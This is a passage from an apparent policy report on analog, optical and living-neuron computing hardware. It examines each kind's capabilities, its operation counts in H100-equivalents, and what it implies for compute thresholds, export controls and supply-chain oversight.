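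The machine solves equations of the form Ax = b for x, where the matrix A and the vector b are known. This is harder than multiplying A by x. The researchers connected a grid of resistive memory to amplifiers in a feedback loop, so the circuit settles on an approximate solution without the steps of a digital algorithm. A second chip multiplies this solution by A to find the remaining error, and the first circuit then solves for a correction. Each cycle adds about three bits of precision.

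The team used this method to invert a 16 × 16 matrix to 24-bit precision, although each memory device stores only three bits. The method takes many small steps. For a 4 × 4 matrix of 12-bit numbers, three cycles required 288 low-precision multiplications by the array.

The speed comparison is with a single core of an H100, which has thousands of them. Zuo and colleagues combined their circuit's measured response times with a model of larger arrays, and projected a speed about ten times that of one core for 128 × 128 matrices. They expect roughly another tenfold gain if a single array could handle the whole matrix, and a fourfold gain from faster amplifiers. These rounded factors multiply to 400, but the thousandfold figure is the paper's best case. The team's largest solving circuit so far is 8 × 8.

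Each GPU core performs a few billion operations per second on this task, so a thousandfold gain would amount to a few trillion, which is useful for a small circuit but far below a whole H100's capacity. The team tested the solver on separating radio signals from several mobile phones. The solver could in principle help with training methods that solve matrix equations, but standard backpropagation relies on matrix multiplication.

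### Why training is harder

Inference does not change the weights, so the chip can write them slowly and check each one. Training changes them repeatedly, and each error affects later calculations. The repeated writing also wears out some types of memory device.

Training by backpropagation multiplies by the weight matrix in the forward pass and by its transpose (the same matrix with rows and columns exchanged) in the backward pass. An analog grid can do both because the chip can also apply voltages to the columns and read currents from the rows. Updating the weights is harder. Each weight needs a correction proportional to its input multiplied by the error at its output.

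Gokmen and Vlasov (2016), in *Acceleration of Deep Neural Network Training with Resistive Cross-Point Devices*, proposed devices that would store and update weights in place. *In-memory Training on Analog Devices with Limited Conductance States* (2025) explains one way to do this with random pulses. The chip sends pulses along the rows with probability proportional to the inputs, and along the columns with probability proportional to the errors. A device changes when two pulses meet, and the whole grid can update at once. If the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.2, pulses meet about 10 per cent of the time (0.5 × 0.2).

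Real devices respond unevenly to upward and downward pulses. In some resistive memories, current flows through a tiny filament that forms and breaks in different ways, so the two pulses do not cancel. In phase-change memory, crystallizing the glass is a different process from turning it back into glass. *Dynamic Symmetric Point Tracking* (2026) describes how this asymmetry makes weights drift during training, even away from the best solution. *In situ Parallel Training of Analog Neural Network Using Electrochemical Random-Access Memory* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) used a type of device that responds more evenly and has hundreds of usable levels.

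Better algorithms can compensate for some of the unevenness. In *Fast and robust analog in-memory deep neural network training* (2024), Rasch, Carta and colleagues collect the corrections in a separate grid and regularly reverse their sign, so that a constant bias cancels out. In simulations, their methods trained benchmark networks to state-of-the-art accuracy. They estimate that updates would run about 100 times faster than if the corrections were calculated digitally.

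In *Making Analog Training Scale*, Wu, Gokmen and colleagues (2026) instead calculate the corrections digitally. They argue that precision matters most at this stage because contributions from different training examples largely cancel. If two contributions are +10.0 and −9.9, the correction is only 0.1, and a small rounding error in either number can exceed it. Their system adds up corrections in digital memory and sends a pulse to a device only once the total is large enough for the device to register.

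The researchers used this method to train language models with 6.8 million to 123.6 million weights in simulation. Prediction error fell with model size almost as quickly as in digital training, in proportion to N^−0.231 rather than N^−0.238, where N is the number of weights, but it was higher at every size. The main experiments used one random starting point for each model, and the researchers did not estimate the energy, area or time that the method's precise converters would need.

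These models are large for analog training, since most earlier studies stopped at a few million weights. Training the largest would take about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations, assuming about 20 tokens per weight, the usual ratio under the scaling rule that Wu and colleagues followed. The EU threshold is more than five million times higher. No analog chip has trained a language model of even this size.

### Counting operations when currents do the adding

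Designers routinely state an analog grid's speed in operations per second, although the grid never carries out a multiplication as a separate step and so arguably performs no operations. One can reconstruct their figures, as IBM's chip shows. Each of its 64 grids replaces 65,536 multiply-accumulates, or 131,072 ordinary operations, and at the fastest setting all the grids complete a matrix-vector multiplication in 133 nanoseconds. Dividing the total number of operations by that time gives 63.1 trillion operations per second, which matches IBM's published speed.

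This is an equivalent digital count, the number of operations a digital computer would need to produce the same result. It also has a theoretical basis. Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues (2026), in *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century*, explain that analog machines can't compute anything that digital ones can't, as long as their results withstand small disturbances. Any practical analog calculation therefore has a digital equivalent, although the digital version might be slow.

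The count also depends on the accuracy required. Ulmann and colleagues describe an analog circuit that solves an equation for exponential decay continuously, and a short digital program that approximates the solution in steps of about three operations each. To follow the decay for five units of time, the program needs about 1,500 operations with a step of 0.01 and about 15,000 with a step of 0.001.

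For some tasks, an analog machine's calculated speed also depends on the digital method used for comparison. Zuo and colleagues calculate their solver's speed from the number of equivalent digital operations, which grows with the cube of the matrix size. That is reasonable for a new matrix. But when many equations share the same matrix, a digital computer can reuse most of its earlier work, and for a 128 × 128 matrix each further solution takes only about a fortieth of the operations. A maker could therefore inflate its figures by comparing its machine with an inefficient digital method.

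Neural networks rarely pose this problem, because the size of the weight matrix fixes the number of multiplications. A regulator can use the same count for a grid that multiplies with light. Splitting numbers into short pieces doesn't change the count either, if the regulator counts only complete multiplications and not the partial ones.

The training method determines how much a literal count would miss. Backpropagation divides its arithmetic about equally among the forward pass, the backward pass and the corrections to the weights. Under the method of Wu and colleagues, the corrections stay digital, so a run equivalent to 10²⁶ operations would still include about 3.3 × 10²⁵ digital ones. That is more than three times the EU threshold but below California's. If the grids also performed the corrections, as Rasch, Carta and colleagues propose, the literal count could be much lower.

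### Factories, materials and converters

None of the analog chips in the table needs extreme ultraviolet lithography or high-bandwidth memory. IBM's two designs need 14-nanometre logic, which American controls on chipmaking equipment treat as advanced. The NOR flash chip and the Peking University solver use 40-nanometre processes, and the solver was made on a commercial manufacturing line. Like SpiNNaker 2, both are therefore unaffected by controls on the newest equipment.

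Controlling a particular memory material would achieve little. *Roadmap to Neuromorphic Computing with Emerging Technologies* (2024) lists resistive, phase-change, magnetic, ferroelectric and electrochemical devices that can all store a matrix, and notes that one type can often replace another. Controlling analog-digital converters would not achieve much either. Export-control lists cover some very fast stand-alone converters, but IBM builds its own into the chip, where each produces a result every 133 nanoseconds at most, a modest speed for a converter.

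The dense flash design depends on a narrower group of suppliers. Only a few companies make 3D NAND, and the prototype also required a custom memory wafer and precise bonding to the logic chip. One of those companies, YMTC, is Chinese, so the United States and its allies could not control the supply alone. If the design can run large language models accurately, a country with its own flash industry and 14-nanometre logic could use it to run models that someone else had trained.

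## Computing with light

Light already carries much of the data in AI data centres. An optical link converts a chip's electrical signals into light, sends it through glass fibre and converts it back at the other end. According to Tom's Hardware's *How optical interconnects and silicon photonics emerged as AI's next hot commodity*, copper cables become impractical beyond a metre or two as the speed of each lane approaches 200 gigabits per second. Nvidia has reportedly committed $4 billion to Coherent and Lumentum, two American makers of optical parts, to secure its supply.

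Optical links do no arithmetic, so they don't affect how a cluster's compute is counted. A thousand H100s have the same combined TPP whether copper or fibre connects them. Fast links make it easier to spread a cluster over several buildings, but the American data-centre rule already counts digitally linked sites as one.

Optical processors, which do part of the arithmetic with light, are a much smaller business. Lightmatter, a Californian company valued at $4.4 billion, has built one of the most advanced, but *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that recent products from Lightmatter and the rest of the field are overwhelmingly links. In Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer*, chief executive Nick Harris presents the processor as research for the future and says that today's problem is connecting millions of chips. Investment in photonics, the technology of controlling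 light, is therefore a poor guide to progress in optical computing.

### Interferometers, modulators and patterned layers

A Mach–Zehnder interferometer splits light between two paths, delays the light in one of them slightly and recombines the two. Waves that arrive in step reinforce each other and waves that arrive out of step cancel, so the delay determines how much light leaves by each of two exits. For two incoming waves with amplitudes x₁ and x₂, the outgoing amplitudes are:

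y₁ = x₁ cos θ − x₂ sin θ

y₂ = x₁ sin θ + x₂ cos θ

The angle θ depends on the delay. If cos θ is 0.8 and sin θ is 0.6, inputs of 1 and 0.5 give outputs of 0.5 and 1. The device has multiplied the vector of inputs by a 2 × 2 matrix just by redirecting light. The power of a wave is proportional to its amplitude squared, so the total is 1.25 both before and after.

A mesh of N(N − 1)/2 interferometers can apply any N × N matrix that conserves power in this way. For other matrices, designers put a row of attenuators between two meshes to dim each beam separately. A 64 × 64 matrix takes 2,016 interferometers in each mesh and 64 attenuators, for a total of 4,096 components, one for each weight. *LightIN* describes a small programmable mesh that acts as one 4 × 4 matrix for light travelling from left to right and as another for light travelling the opposite way.

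Some designs don't use interference and represent each input by the brightness of a beam and each weight by the fraction of light a modulator lets through. A detector then adds up the light that arrives. Diffractive designs instead pass light through a patterned layer that delays it by different amounts at different points. The light from each point spreads and overlaps with the rest, so every point on the far side receives a weighted sum of all the inputs. This takes almost no power, but the pattern usually fixes the weights. Liu, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Recent breakthroughs in large-scale integrated photonic computing*, consider diffractive networks most effective for specific image-processing tasks.

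All these designs are attractive because the multiplication itself uses little energy. Most of the energy goes into preparing the inputs and reading the outputs. Doubling the width of a matrix doubles the number of inputs and outputs but quadruples the number of multiplications, so a larger optical core should use less energy per operation.

The laser limits this saving. Zhu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Photonics for Machine Intelligence*, model its electrical power as roughly proportional to:

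10^(L/10) × 2ᵇ ÷ η

L is the light lost on the way, in decibels, b is the number of bits in the output, and η is the share of the laser's electricity that becomes light. A loss of 10 decibels leaves a tenth of the light, so the laser needs ten times the power, and each extra bit doubles the power needed. A larger mesh puts more components in the light's path. *All-optical temporal integration mediated by subwavelength heat antennas* reports that losses and the size of the components have made it hard to go beyond 64 × 64 weights. Converters add to the energy use, as they do in analog electronic chips, and Zhu and colleagues warn that efficiency figures often cover only the optical core, leaving out the laser and the converters.

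### Why most optical computers are partly electronic

Between matrix multiplications, a neural network applies a nonlinear function, such as setting all negative numbers to zero. Without this step, extra layers would add nothing, because multiplying by a hundred matrices in turn is the same as multiplying by one. Light is poorly suited to this because beams barely affect each other in common materials. *Memory in Integrated Photonic Neural Networks* (2026) explains that designers therefore often convert the light to an electrical signal or use resonant structures to strengthen the interaction. Penn Engineering has announced a chip that performs nonlinear functions with light, but most larger systems use electronics for them.

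Storage is also difficult because a memory cell can't hold light the way it holds electric charge. Phase-change materials can hold weights on an optical chip without power, but Liu and colleagues note that these materials switch slowly and wear out. Most designs keep weights and intermediate results in electronic memory.

Language models use that memory heavily. In the attention step, a transformer multiplies matrices it has just computed from the text, so neither matrix stays fixed. Interferometer meshes usually have slow phase shifters and work best with weights that rarely change, as Zhu and colleagues point out. Lightmatter concedes that moving data already takes at least as much energy and time as the computation. The energy and time spent moving data would remain even if multiplication took none.

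### Five optical systems

Lightmatter's processor runs standard neural networks, which few optical machines have done. It has four 128 × 128 optical cores, so it can apply 65,536 weights at a time. The company rates it at 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Its test programs included the image recogniser ResNet, the early language model BERT and a program that plays Atari games. Liu and colleagues report that a version of ResNet kept 97.8 per cent of its 32-bit accuracy without retraining on a standard set of small images in ten categories. To preserve accuracy, the processor groups numbers into blocks that share a scale factor, multiplies short integers optically, and amplifies the result so that the converter does not lose its smallest digits.

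The processor draws 78 watts of electrical power and uses 1.6 watts of light, which gives about 0.8 trillion operations per second per watt. An H100 performs about 1.4 trillion at 16 bits. The converters are inside the package, so the 78 watts presumably include them. But a laser consumes more power than it emits, and Lightmatter does not say whether the 78 watts include that extra power. About fifteen of these processors match one H100, so matching 10,000 H100s would take about 150,000 processors and 12 megawatts, compared with 7 megawatts for the GPUs. Such a system would be harder to hide than the GPUs it replaced.

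Lightelligence, which operates in Singapore and China, built its PACE processor for optimisation problems. *Photonic computer chips perform as well as purely electronic counterparts, say researchers* (Dumé, 2025) describes the procedure. Sixty-four beams, each either on or off, pass through a 64 × 64 array of modulators, and detectors add up the results. Electronics compare each sum with a threshold to produce 64 new on-or-off values, and the cycle repeats until the values settle. This can solve problems such as dividing a network into two groups with as many connections as possible between them.

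Dumé reports that PACE solves one such problem in five nanoseconds, 500 times faster than the best GPU-based systems. Liu and colleagues, who work for Lightelligence, report that a single cycle takes 3 nanoseconds, so the five nanoseconds may be the time for one step rather than a whole solution. At that speed, PACE performs about 2.7 trillion operations per second, with an average accuracy of 7.61 bits. Its advantage is that it responds quickly to small problems, which matters little for training or running a large model. Lightelligence's *PACE® 2* describes a successor with a 128 × 128 matrix.

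Microsoft's analog optical computer avoids most conversions between analog and digital by keeping its signals analog until the final answer. *Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization* (Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues) describes a machine with 16 tiny LEDs, 16 detectors and two panels of adjustable pixels that hold the weights. Analog circuits perform the nonlinear step, and the signal loops through the optics and circuits about every 20 nanoseconds until it stops changing. The machine holds 256 weights at 9-bit precision. It classified about 95 per cent of a standard set of handwritten digits correctly, or 98 per cent when it used 16 sets of weights in turn. But an ordinary computer first reduces each 784-pixel image to 16 numbers, which takes 12,544 weights, so the optics hold only about 2 per cent of the weights in the 256-weight version.

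The widely reported efficiency of 500 trillion operations per second per watt is a projection. It assumes a machine whose 25 modules hold 100 million weights, and which performs 400 quadrillion operations per second and draws 800 watts. Fifty such machines would match 10,000 H100s at 8 bits while drawing only 40 kilowatts, which would make power consumption much less useful for finding AI data centres. Counted the same way, the existing machine performs about 26 billion operations per second, less than a ten-millionth of the projected speed.

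Taichi, from Tsinghua University in Beijing, combines fixed diffractive layers with a small adjustable mesh. *Large-scale distributed diffractive-interference hybrid photonic chiplets* (Chen and Shen, 2024) reports that only 3.8 per cent of 4,256 neurons, or about 160, are reconfigurable. Tsinghua University's *Large-scale photonic chiplet Taichi empowers 160-TOPS/W artificial general intelligence* (2024) gives accuracies of 91.89 per cent on handwritten characters from many alphabets and 87.74 per cent on photographs in 100 categories. Taichi also composed music in the style of Bach. These results are respectable for an optical chip but fall far short of artificial general intelligence. The university describes Taichi's efficiency of 160 trillion operations per second per watt as "on-chip", so the figure may exclude external lasers and converters.

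Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *All optical synthesis chip for large scale intelligent semantic vision generation*, used LightGen, a chip from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, to create images, remove noise, change artistic styles and produce three-dimensional scenes. Lightelligence's summary, *All-optical chips for large-scale intelligent vision generation* (2026), says that LightGen has over two million photonic neurons, makes 512 × 512-pixel pictures of animals and matches established image models on specific tasks. It also gives a speed of 35,700 trillion operations per second and an efficiency of 664 trillion operations per second per watt, which implies a power draw of about 54 watts. Chen and colleagues call these measurements "end-to-end", but the summary does not break down the power.

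| System | Weights or neurons | Rated speed, trillion operations per second | Nominal H100-equivalents | Are lasers and converters counted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightmatter processor | 65,536 weights at a time | 65.5 at 16 bits | 0.07 | Converters presumably; laser's electricity unclear |
| PACE | 4,096 weights | 2.7, with one-bit inputs | 0.001 | Liu and colleagues give no power figure |
| Microsoft, as built | 256 weights | 0.03 | 0.00001 | Efficiency is projected, not measured |
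| Taichi | 4,256 neurons, mostly fixed | No total given | – | Unclear; efficiency is "on-chip" |
| LightGen | over 2 million neurons | 35,700 | 18 | Described as end-to-end, without a breakdown |

LightGen's speed shows how misleading an operation count can be for a diffractive machine. Lightelligence adds that a faster device for feeding in images would raise the theoretical speed to 5.69 × 10⁹ trillion operations per second. At that rate, LightGen would perform 10²⁶ operations in about five hours, but it would only be processing images. The count grows each time light passes through the pattern, even if a digital computer could do the same task with fewer operations. *A 262 TOPS Hyperdimensional Photonic AI Accelerator* (2025) likewise reports 262 trillion operations per second for a system that its developers tested on handwritten digits and detecting network attacks.

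Lightmatter's processor is easier to rate, since it runs known networks and the company states a bit length. Its TPP would be about 1,050, below the American limit of 4,800. LightGen comes closer to Wassenaar's definition of an optical computer, because light passes directly from one of its optical stages to the next.

### Training with light

Optical processors have mostly run networks that researchers trained on ordinary computers, since backpropagation suits light no better than it suits analog electronics.

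*Streamlined optical training of large-scale modern deep learning architectures* (2024) avoids part of the problem with a method called direct feedback alignment. This method multiplies the error by a random matrix and sends the result straight to each layer, instead of passing the error back through the network's own weights. The matrix never changes, so an optical device can apply it without being reprogrammed. The experiment trained networks with more than a billion weights, including transformers, using a device that performed up to 1,500 trillion operations per second on less than 30 watts.

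This is by far the largest model in these optical experiments, but electronics still did much of the training. The optical device could not run the network forwards, because that requires the trained weights, and it did not calculate the final corrections to those weights. If these two tasks take the same two-thirds share of the arithmetic as in backpropagation, a run equivalent to 10²⁶ operations would still need about 6.7 × 10²⁵ digital operations, which is several times the EU threshold but below California's. The random matrix also gives only a rough indication of how each layer should change, so an operation done optically does not necessarily contribute as much to training as one in backpropagation.

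Other groups have trained the optical hardware itself. *120 GOPS Photonic tensor core in thin-film lithium niobate* reports a device that learned to classify 112 × 112-pixel images and can update its weights 60 billion times a second. Its speed of 120 billion operations per second is about 1/16,000 of an H100's at 8 bits. Tsinghua University has developed "fully-forward-mode" training, which uses the symmetry of light's path to avoid a separate backward calculation. None of these experiments trained a large language model entirely with light.

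### Lasers, materials and packaging

Optical parts gain little from the newest process nodes because the wavelength of light limits how small they can be. PACE uses a 28-nanometre control chip and Lightmatter's processor uses a 12-nanometre one, and Dumé reports that both teams used standard chipmaking processes. Controls on extreme ultraviolet lithography would not prevent either design from being made.

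They need other specialised inputs instead. Silicon is a poor light source, so most optical systems use lasers made from compounds such as indium phosphide. China has restricted exports of that material since 2025, and Western laser makers depend on it, according to Tom's Hardware. Chinese manufacturers of optical links buy lasers from Lumentum, Coherent and Mitsubishi Electric, and signal-processing chips from Broadcom and Marvell, so neither side controls the whole supply chain. Restricting these inputs to stop optical processors would also disrupt the far larger trade in optical links, on which GPU data centres and telephone networks rely.

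Controls on lasers would not cover every design either, because Microsoft's machine uses LEDs and other consumer-grade components. Controls on modulators would have little effect because designers can choose among silicon, lithium niobate and barium titanate, although the last two are less mature.

Packaging and memory may be better points of control. Lightmatter stacks optical and electronic chips with a total of 50 billion transistors in one package, and PACE needs its electronics bonded within micrometres of the optical parts. Memory matters more as models grow. Lightmatter's processor would have to load new weights about 15 million times to use every weight of a trillion-weight model once. An optical computer that ran such models quickly would need very fast electronic memory, and the United States already restricts exports of high-bandwidth memory.

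### China's photonic programme

China is investing in both optical links and optical processors. The CHIPX pilot line in Wuxi, which Tom's Hardware calls the country's first dedicated photonic chip factory, began mass-producing six-inch photonic wafers in 2025. Shanghai opened a state laboratory for photonic computing in June 2026, alongside Lightelligence, which had recently gone public. Another company, Prinano, claims to have made photonic chips by pressing patterns onto whole wafers instead of printing them with light, but has not disclosed its yield or production volume.

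The Wuxi line is weaker evidence than the Shanghai laboratory of a programme to build AI processors, because photonic wafers can also be used to make optical links. Chinese companies already ship nearly two-thirds of the world's optical transceivers, the modules that send and receive data in these links, so China has a commercial reason to build such factories even if optical processors never compete with GPUs.

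Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese officials "note photonic chips don't require the EUV lithography tools Washington has cut off". The article paraphrases the officials without naming them. One can reasonably infer from the remark that China is pursuing optical computing to get around the chip controls, but it doesn't amount to an official plan to do so. Avoiding extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography is also not an advantage unique to optical processors, because Chinese factories already make 7-nanometre electronic chips without it.

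## Computers made of living neurons

To build a living-neuron computer, researchers grow nerve cells on a grid of electrodes. They send the cells electrical pulses and treat the pulses the cells produce as the output. The machine has no store of weights that an engineer can read and copy, whereas even an optical processor has one. So far, these machines have done little more than play simple video games poorly and help to recognise voices.

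### From stem cells to a working culture

Most projects start with human blood or skin cells. Technicians turn these into stem cells, which can develop into many kinds of tissue, and then turn the stem cells into neurons. The neurons grow branches and connect to each other without anyone planning the wiring.

Electrodes under the cells detect the electrical pulses that neurons produce when they fire, and can also stimulate the cells with small pulses. A conventional computer turns information into a pattern of stimulation and translates firing in chosen areas into a command. In a closed loop, the command affects the stimulation the cells receive next. Connections between neurons strengthen or weaken with activity, so this feedback can change how the cells respond later.

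A flat culture is a single layer of cells spread over the electrodes, while an organoid is a ball of several types of cell. Researchers can also use either as a reservoir, a fixed filter that turns a signal into a complicated pattern of firing. A digital program then learns to interpret the pattern, so the tissue doesn't have to learn anything.

### DishBrain's games of Pong

The best-documented experiment is DishBrain, from the Australian company Cortical Labs and several universities. *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022) describes flat cultures of neurons connected to a simplified version of Pong, an arcade game in which the player moves a paddle to hit a ball. Each culture had about 800,000 mouse cells or a million human ones. Eight electrodes signalled the ball's position by where and how often they pulsed. Firing in one area of the culture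 moved the paddle up, and firing in another moved it down.

After a hit, all the electrodes delivered the same regular burst for a tenth of a second. After a miss, the culture received four seconds of unpredictable pulses and the ball restarted in a random direction. The design drew on the free energy principle, a theory developed by Karl Friston, a neuroscientist on the team. According to this theory, neural systems act to make their inputs more predictable. If so, the cells should change their firing in ways that reduce misses.

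The team compared 239 sessions of full play with 160 control sessions. In the controls, the paddle responded to an electrode array without cells, to a culture that received no information about the ball, or to random noise in software. Only the cultures playing the full game improved between the first five minutes and the next fifteen, when their average rallies were also longer than those of every control group.

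The advantage was clearer on some measures than on others. Human cultures began significantly worse than the cell-free arrays and the random noise, so part of their improvement was recovery from a poor start. Mouse cultures did not miss the serve significantly less often than the cell-free arrays.

Another 486 sessions tested the effect of the feedback. Cultures improved over time when a miss triggered unpredictable pulses. They did not improve when a miss triggered only a pause, or when the ball kept bouncing after a miss, although they still received signals about its position. This suggests the improvement depended on feedback. But Kagan and colleagues call their conclusions about the closed loop tentative, because the pattern of stimulation also differed between the control experiments.

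The DishBrain cultures did not reliably keep their improvement from one session to the next, and seemed to relearn the game each time. A conventional network, by contrast, keeps its weights after training, so its developer can add to what it has learned over months.

### The dispute over learning and "sentience"

The paper's title claimed that the neurons "exhibit sentience", which most people would take to mean that they could feel. *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023), a letter from 30 researchers, defended what it called a "widespread negative reaction from the scientific community". The researchers objected to the paper's central claim that a single layer of neurons had displayed "intelligent and sentient behavior".

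The DishBrain team had defined sentience as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes, which does not require feeling or awareness. Kagan, Razi and colleagues replied in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* (2023) that they had meant the word in a "deflationary" technical sense common in work on the free energy principle. They noted that researchers had identified at least 71 definitions of intelligence, and proposed that papers include glossaries. They denied overselling the work but accepted that their introduction had left out earlier research the critics named.

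The reply offered no new experiments and dealt mostly with terminology. The data support the modest claim that feedback changed the cultures' behaviour for the length of a session. One can call this learning without concluding that the cells understood a game. A 2022 expert comment published by the Science Media Centre, a British press service, described the results as "simple (albeit interesting and scientifically important) circuit responses". For compute oversight, the size and duration of the effect matter more than whether it is called learning.

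### Brainoware and FinalSpark's shared organoids

Cai, Ao and colleagues (2023), in *Brain organoid reservoir computing for artificial intelligence*, used a brain organoid as a reservoir in a system called Brainoware. Guo, who led the team, explains that ordinary silicon hardware handles the input and output. Training adjusts the output layer. In its simplest form, this layer takes a weighted sum of the firing at the electrodes, and the program adjusts the weights until the sum gives the right answer. The method works if different inputs produce firing patterns distinct enough for this sum to separate them.

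Brainoware recognised voices and predicted the behaviour of a nonlinear equation. ScienceAlert's *Scientists built a functional computer with human brain tissue* reports that it was slightly less accurate than a purely electronic AI system. Cai and colleagues call the reservoir "adaptive", so the organoid may not have been a completely fixed filter. Even so, good results from such a system are weaker evidence than DishBrain's that the tissue learned, because the digital program learns too.

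FinalSpark, a Swiss company, lets outside researchers experiment on its organoids over the internet. *Advanced Brain‐on‐a‐Chip for Wetware Computing* (2025), a review, says its Neuroplatform offers 16 organoids around the clock. Each is about half a millimetre across and sits on eight electrodes, according to *Encoding tactile stimuli for Braille recognition with organoids* (2026), a Braille-reading study that used the platform. Users stimulate the organoids and read their responses with Python programs. *Biocomputing* (2026) reports that FinalSpark gave nine universities free access.

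The company acknowledges that the main difficulty is changing how living networks respond. A programmer can change an artificial network's responses instantly by updating its weights, but living networks need entirely new methods, according to *Open and remotely accessible Neuroplatform for research in wetware computing* (Jordan, Kutter and colleagues, 2024). The platform exists largely to help researchers look for those methods.

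### The CL1, Doom and the Singapore rack

Cortical Labs sells the CL1, a self-contained machine with neurons on a silicon chip and a life-support system to keep them alive. The company also rents out remote access to its machines. In early 2026 it released a video of 200,000 human neurons playing Doom, a 1993 shooting game. Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom* reports that the character moved clumsily and died often.

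Sean Cole, an independent researcher, paired the neurons with a standard learning algorithm, and the combination played better than the algorithm alone. This suggests the cells contributed something, but they could have done so as a reservoir, without learning. A stricter test would be to replace them with random signals or a recording of an untrained culture.

On 6 August 2026, the National University of Singapore's medical school, the data-centre company DayOne and Cortical Labs showed guests a rack of 20 CL1s. DayOne (2026) calls it the first independently operated server rack of its kind and presents the technology as a "complement" to silicon. In the same announcement, Cortical Labs' chief executive, Hon Weng Chong, says the company hopes to find uses in drug discovery, robotics, cybersecurity and fraud detection.

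TechSpot's *That Doom-running, human brain cell-powered computer is headed for data centers* reports plans for larger installations, with 120 units in Melbourne and up to 1,000 in Singapore. Tom's Hardware's *Human brain cells set to power two new data centers* gives a price of about $35,000 per unit. The table assumes that each unit costs this much, draws 25 watts and contains 800,000 neurons, which is the CL1's maximum and about one hundred-thousandth of the number in a human brain.

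| Installation | CL1 units | Neurons | Share of a human brain's neurons | Price | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore, August 2026 | 20 | 16 million | 0.02% | $0.7 million | 0.5 kW |
| Melbourne, planned | 120 | 96 million | 0.1% | $4.2 million | 3 kW |
| Singapore, full plan | 1,000 | 800 million | 1% | $35 million | 25 kW |
| Hypothetical, brain-sized | 100,000 | 80 billion | about 100% | $3.5 billion | 2.5 MW |

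With 200,000 neurons per unit, as in the Doom demonstration, the last row would need four times as many machines. Chong has said the system uses less energy than a handheld calculator, but that cannot be true of a complete 25-watt unit. Stan (2026), in *A data centre rack running on living neurons is now operating*, points out that the Singapore announcement promised energy savings without giving any energy figures. Low power use also doesn't show that the machine is efficient unless someone measures how much useful work it does.

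### Comparing a culture with an H100

Any rating of a culture in H100-equivalents is speculative, but a rough estimate is possible. If each of 800,000 neurons fires once a second and has 1,000 connections, the culture performs 800 million synaptic operations per second, or 1.6 billion ordinary operations at the conversion rate used for spiking chips. That is less than a millionth of an H100's 8-bit speed, and the culture would take about 200 million years to perform 10²⁵ operations.

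Living neurons may do more than add up spikes. Brett Kagan, Cortical Labs' chief scientific officer, argues that each can hold at least three interacting states at once, whereas a transistor is either on or off. But even if every synaptic event did a thousand times as much computation as the calculation assumes, the culture would have less than 0.1% of an H100's speed. The calculation also overstates the culture's useful speed, because it counts all firing and nobody can direct most of it towards a chosen task.

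Engineers cannot load an existing model's weights into a culture, so a living-neuron computer cannot run a released open-weight model. Running such a model is the easiest route to dangerous capability on other hardware. Cultures can change with experience, but no experiment has trained one on anything like language. Each CL1 holds a separate culture, and connecting a thousand of them electronically would not give them the dense wiring of a brain.

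### Why more cells would not be enough

Blood vessels carry oxygen and nutrients to every part of a brain. An organoid without them depends on what seeps in through its surface. Doubling its diameter gives it about eight times as many cells but only four times as much surface, so cells in the middle of a large organoid starve. *Engineering brain organoids for functional validation and translational applications* (2026) reviews attempts to grow blood vessels in organoids. Flat cultures avoid this problem because they are thin, but Kagan and colleagues describe the wiring of their single-layer culture as extremely simple, even compared with a small animal's brain.

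The cells also die. A CL1 keeps its neurons alive for up to six months, and FinalSpark's organoids last about 100 days, so a year-long training run would outlast the tissue in either system. Replacements take time to grow. With one of the methods used for DishBrain, human cells needed about 80 days before they were ready for experiments.

A bigger culture would be of little use if information could enter it only slowly. DishBrain's eight input electrodes could together deliver at most 320 pulses per second at the highest rate the team used to encode the ball's position. Each recording electrode picks up activity from its surroundings, and the system could not identify in real time which part of a neuron a signal came from. More electrodes would help, but someone would still have to work out how to encode a difficult problem as pulses and how to interpret the answer.

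Cultures also vary from one to the next. Cells settle unevenly on the electrodes, and in DishBrain a culture whose activity was too lopsided performed no better than the controls. Each new culture forms a different network, so a laboratory can't rely on a replacement to behave as designed, as a chipmaker can when replacing a faulty chip.

The hardest obstacle to developing AI with living neurons may be copying a trained culture. A company can train a digital model once and run it on thousands of machines, but it would have to train each culture separately and train a replacement whenever one died. Copying a culture would require measuring the strength of its connections and reproducing them in new tissue, which nobody can do. Over several decades, engineers could plausibly add blood vessels to support larger cultures and many more electrodes to record from and stimulate them. Those improvements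 alone would not let developers copy what a culture had learned.

### Cell suppliers, laboratories and ethics committees

One reason to worry about living neurons is that little of the present oversight system applies to them. A culture has no TPP, and the silicon beneath it only delivers and records signals, so rating that chip would not measure the cells. Restricting the source of the cells is also impractical. Smithsonian Magazine's *A clump of human brain cells on a computer chip* reports that the Doom neurons came largely from Chong's own cells, and Kagan says that a small sample of blood or skin can yield an "indefinite supply". Nor can an auditor copy a culture's weights and test them elsewhere to find out what it has learned.

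Building a computer from living neurons takes more than donated cells. The DishBrain team obtained its stem-cell lines under formal transfer agreements, used specialised electrode arrays, and had to keep everything sterile and change the stem cells' nutrient fluid every day. A government could ask suppliers of cell lines and arrays to report unusually large orders. It could also work with the operators of remote platforms, who control access and can record what each customer does, much as a cloud provider can. However, medical research uses the same supplies, so strict licensing would mostly burden laboratories that study diseases and test drugs.

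Some projects undergo ethics review before they begin. An animal ethics committee approved DishBrain's work with mice, and Cortical Labs and FinalSpark both work with bioethicists. According to *Biocomputing*, Thomas Hartung, a biocomputing researcher at Johns Hopkins University, has an ethicist at all his lab's meetings, although he thinks the experiments are still far from producing anything of real concern to ethicists. Watson raises the possibility that biological computers could suffer, which is a reason for these reviews even if the machines never become powerful.

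Regulators would learn about a project early through these reviews, but the reviewers would be assessing donors' consent, ownership of the tissue and possible consciousness. A culture could raise serious concerns in all three areas and still be useless for a cyberattack. Reviewers would need different expertise to judge what a living-neuron computer could do, and a secret state programme might never submit its work to them.

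## Brain emulation and learning as efficient as the brain's

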